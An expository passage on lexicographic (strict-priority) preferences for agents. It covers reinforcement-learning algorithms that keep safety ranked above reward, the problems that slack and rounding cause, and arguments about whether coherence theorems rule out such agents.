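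Lexicographic agents satisfy Independence, and Shakerinava and colleagues show that they also keep a useful property of ordinary reinforcement learning. With finitely many states and actions, and discounts below 1 in every component, some deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is best from every starting state. In a constrained Markov decision process, the best policy may have to randomise or depend on the starting state.

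The theorem doesn't directly cover the safety reward, because the safety component has no discount, so a late accident counts as much as an early one. The conclusion still holds if the discounts on the reward component are below 1. We first keep only the actions that minimise the probability of ever reaching an unsafe event. Every policy that uses only these actions has the same probability of safety from any given state, so choosing among these policies is an ordinary discounted problem.

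A constraint can produce the same behavior as a lexicographic rule. In another example from Shakerinava and colleagues, an agent has to reach a target by a short path without crossing a dangerous region. The agent cuts through the region if danger carries a finite penalty or if a constraint allows some danger. It goes around if the constraint allows none, as it does under the lexicographic rule. But if every path crosses the region, no path satisfies the zero-danger constraint, while the lexicographic rule still picks the least dangerous one.

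Both approaches now appear in work on language models. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) trains models on a weighted sum of some objectives while requiring others to reach minimum levels. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) proposes that frontier AI systems first discard actions that violate constraints such as privacy or non-deception, then optimise softer preferences such as style. If the filter only passes or rejects each action and the softer preferences have a utility function, the whole ranking also has one under certainty, by the earlier rule for a countable first criterion. Representing the ranking with real numbers becomes a problem when the system also ranks violations by degree on a continuous scale.

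### Algorithms that keep the order

According to Shakerinava and colleagues, Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári studied lexicographic reinforcement learning in 1998. In 2015, Wray and co-authors gave an algorithm that provably converges if each objective has some slack, meaning the agent may fall slightly short of the best possible value. In 2022, Skalse and co-authors published a family of algorithms with convergence guarantees.

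*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) gives an algorithm that allows slack. In each state, the algorithm calculates the expected future cost of every action under the first objective and keeps the actions whose cost is within ε of the lowest. It then repeats this for each later objective in turn, using only the remaining actions. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) uses a strict order for agents that follow norms. Its agent first minimises the expected number of violations, then another measure of non-compliance, and only then maximises reward.

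An agent can't compare every action in turn when actions vary continuously, as the angle of a steering wheel does. *LPPG-RL* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses gradients instead. An objective's gradient is the direction of change in the policy's parameters that improves the objective fastest. The method starts with the gradient of the lowest priority and finds the closest direction that, for small steps, makes no higher priority worse. For example, if safety ranks above speed and their gradients are (1, 0) and (−1, 1), the method moves in the direction (0, 1), which improves speed and leaves safety unchanged.

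In the example, this rule prevents losses in safety but leaves safety where it is, even if it could be much better. Qiu and colleagues therefore choose a random number N at each update and train only on the top N objectives, so that each objective regularly becomes the one to improve.

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on a two-dimensional map where an agent had to stay within the boundary, avoid an obstacle and reach one or two goals, in that order of priority. With one goal, two earlier methods scored higher on reaching it but failed to avoid the obstacle, while the new method completed all the tasks. With two goals, leaving out the random choice of N made the agent favour the lower-priority goal. These results support the design, but only in a simple environment where the agent can satisfy both safety requirements completely. They also report that earlier methods need thresholds tuned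 to the size of the rewards, and that weighted sums need extreme weights and still don't guarantee the priorities.

More recent work extends the idea to bandit problems, in which a program repeatedly chooses from a set of options and learns from noisy rewards. *Efficient Online Lexicographic Generalized Low-Rank Matrix Bandits* (2026) describes a method that filters the options by one objective after another. The method's bound on the total shortfall in the top objective doesn't depend on the parameter that describes trade-offs between objectives, unlike the bound for a method that adds the objectives together.

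*Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) trains language models on a primary objective and auxiliary ones, including settings where safety comes before helpfulness. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes such methods as lexicographic optimisation, but one mechanism it presents adjusts gradient weights according to the model's confidence in the priorities. A finite weight can strongly favour safety without giving it strict priority.

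### Whether the lower priority ever counts

The main practical objection to strict priority is that, under uncertainty, the lower criterion almost never matters. Two plans rarely have exactly the same probability of an accident. If one is safer by one part in a trillion, a lexicographic agent chooses it, however much less it earns. The delivery robot might never leave the depot. It should even stop thinking about earnings if it could use that time to reduce risk slightly. When the agent estimates risk from data, random errors make most equally safe plans appear to differ in risk, so the lower criterion doesn't decide between those plans either.

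The objection is weaker when the agent can fully satisfy the first criterion. On the map used by Qiu and colleagues, many paths avoid the obstacle and stay within the boundary, so the agent chooses among them based on the goals. The red state in the four-step example also has an exact tie. Shakerinava and colleagues suggest priorities such as keeping an AI system inside a sandbox, a closed environment for running software. They accept that objectives that never allow trade-offs may be less common in practice.

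Slack lets the lower criterion affect the choice in other cases, but the resulting preferences no longer form an ordering. Suppose the robot ignores differences in safety of up to 0.01 and has these three plans.

| Plan | Safety | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.900 | 300 |
| B | 0.906 | 200 |
| C | 0.912 | 100 |

Pairwise comparisons form a cycle here: A beats B and B beats C on earnings, but C beats A on safety because the difference of 0.012 exceeds the slack of 0.01. Algorithms usually avoid such cycles by measuring slack from the safest available plan. When all three plans are available, the robot then discards A and chooses B. If C becomes unavailable, A is within 0.01 of the safest remaining plan, and the robot chooses A. No preference ordering produces both choices, so no utility function does either.

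Fixed levels avoid this inconsistency under certainty. If the robot rounds safety down to a multiple of 0.01 before comparing plans, its ranking is complete and transitive, and a utility function can represent it. However, rounding probabilities conflicts with Independence. A robot that rounds the chance of an accident down to a whole percentage prefers a well-paid plan with a 0.4% chance to a badly paid plan with none, because both chances round to 0%. If each plan is mixed equally with a third lottery that has a 1.8% chance of an accident, the chances become 1.1% and 0.9%. These round down to 1% and 0%, so the robot prefers the mixture with the badly paid plan.

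A large finite weight on safety keeps completeness, transitivity, Independence and Continuity, but lets the agent trade some safety for earnings. A designer who can name an acceptable rate of exchange should probably use a weight. Strict priority is more suitable when exact ties are common or when no rate is acceptable, and slack is more suitable when small differences in the estimates are mostly noise.

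### Whether coherence rules out lexicographic agents

Many writers on AI safety have argued that advanced agents will maximise expected utility, because agents that don't are liable to pursue dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. If the argument were right, and if "utility" meant a real number, advanced agents could not have lexicographic preferences.

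In *There are no coherence theorems*, EJT checked the theorems these writers cite and found that none supports the claim. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, connects four axioms with expected utility but doesn't mention dominated strategies. Some philosophers defend the axioms with money pumps, which are series of trades that leave an agent worse off even though it knew about them in advance. Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book gives such an argument for each of the four axioms. EJT replies that the argument for Continuity assumes complete preferences, and that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid money pumps by refusing any option worse than one it has already turned down.

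That reply doesn't apply to a lexicographic agent, whose preferences are complete, but such an agent has another defence. Suppose its utilities are vectors, and one strategy does at least as well as another in each of finitely many possible cases and better in a case with positive probability. The difference between the two vectors is then zero or lexicographically positive in each case, and the probability-weighted sum of these differences is lexicographically positive. The agent therefore prefers the first strategy and never plans to follow the second. Because its preferences satisfy Independence, it also has no reason to abandon its plan as it learns which events have occurred.

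The agent may give up a lot of earnings for a tiny gain in safety. This strategy is not dominated, because it is better in the respect the agent cares about most, though an observer might call it a loss. An argument for Continuity therefore has to rest on something other than this kind of loss.

Pedersen and Alexander (2025), in *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory*, reach a more general result for gambles, which pay a real number in each possible state of the world. Bruno de Finetti required that an agent not accept a set of exchanges that is certain to lose at least some fixed amount. Pedersen and Alexander generalise this requirement and drop several of his other assumptions. Complete preferences on a suitable space of gambles meet the generalised requirement exactly when an expected value represents them. These expected values may come from a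 number system that extends the real numbers and can include infinitesimals.

An agent might rank gambles on two states by the payoff in the first state, using the payoff in the second only to break ties. This ranking is coherent, and we can represent it by giving the second state an infinitesimal probability. De Finetti's theory excludes it because the theory also requires every gamble to be exactly as good as some guaranteed real sum. A gamble that pays 1 in the first state and nothing in the second is better than every guaranteed sum below 1 but worse than a guaranteed 1, so no guaranteed sum is exactly as good.
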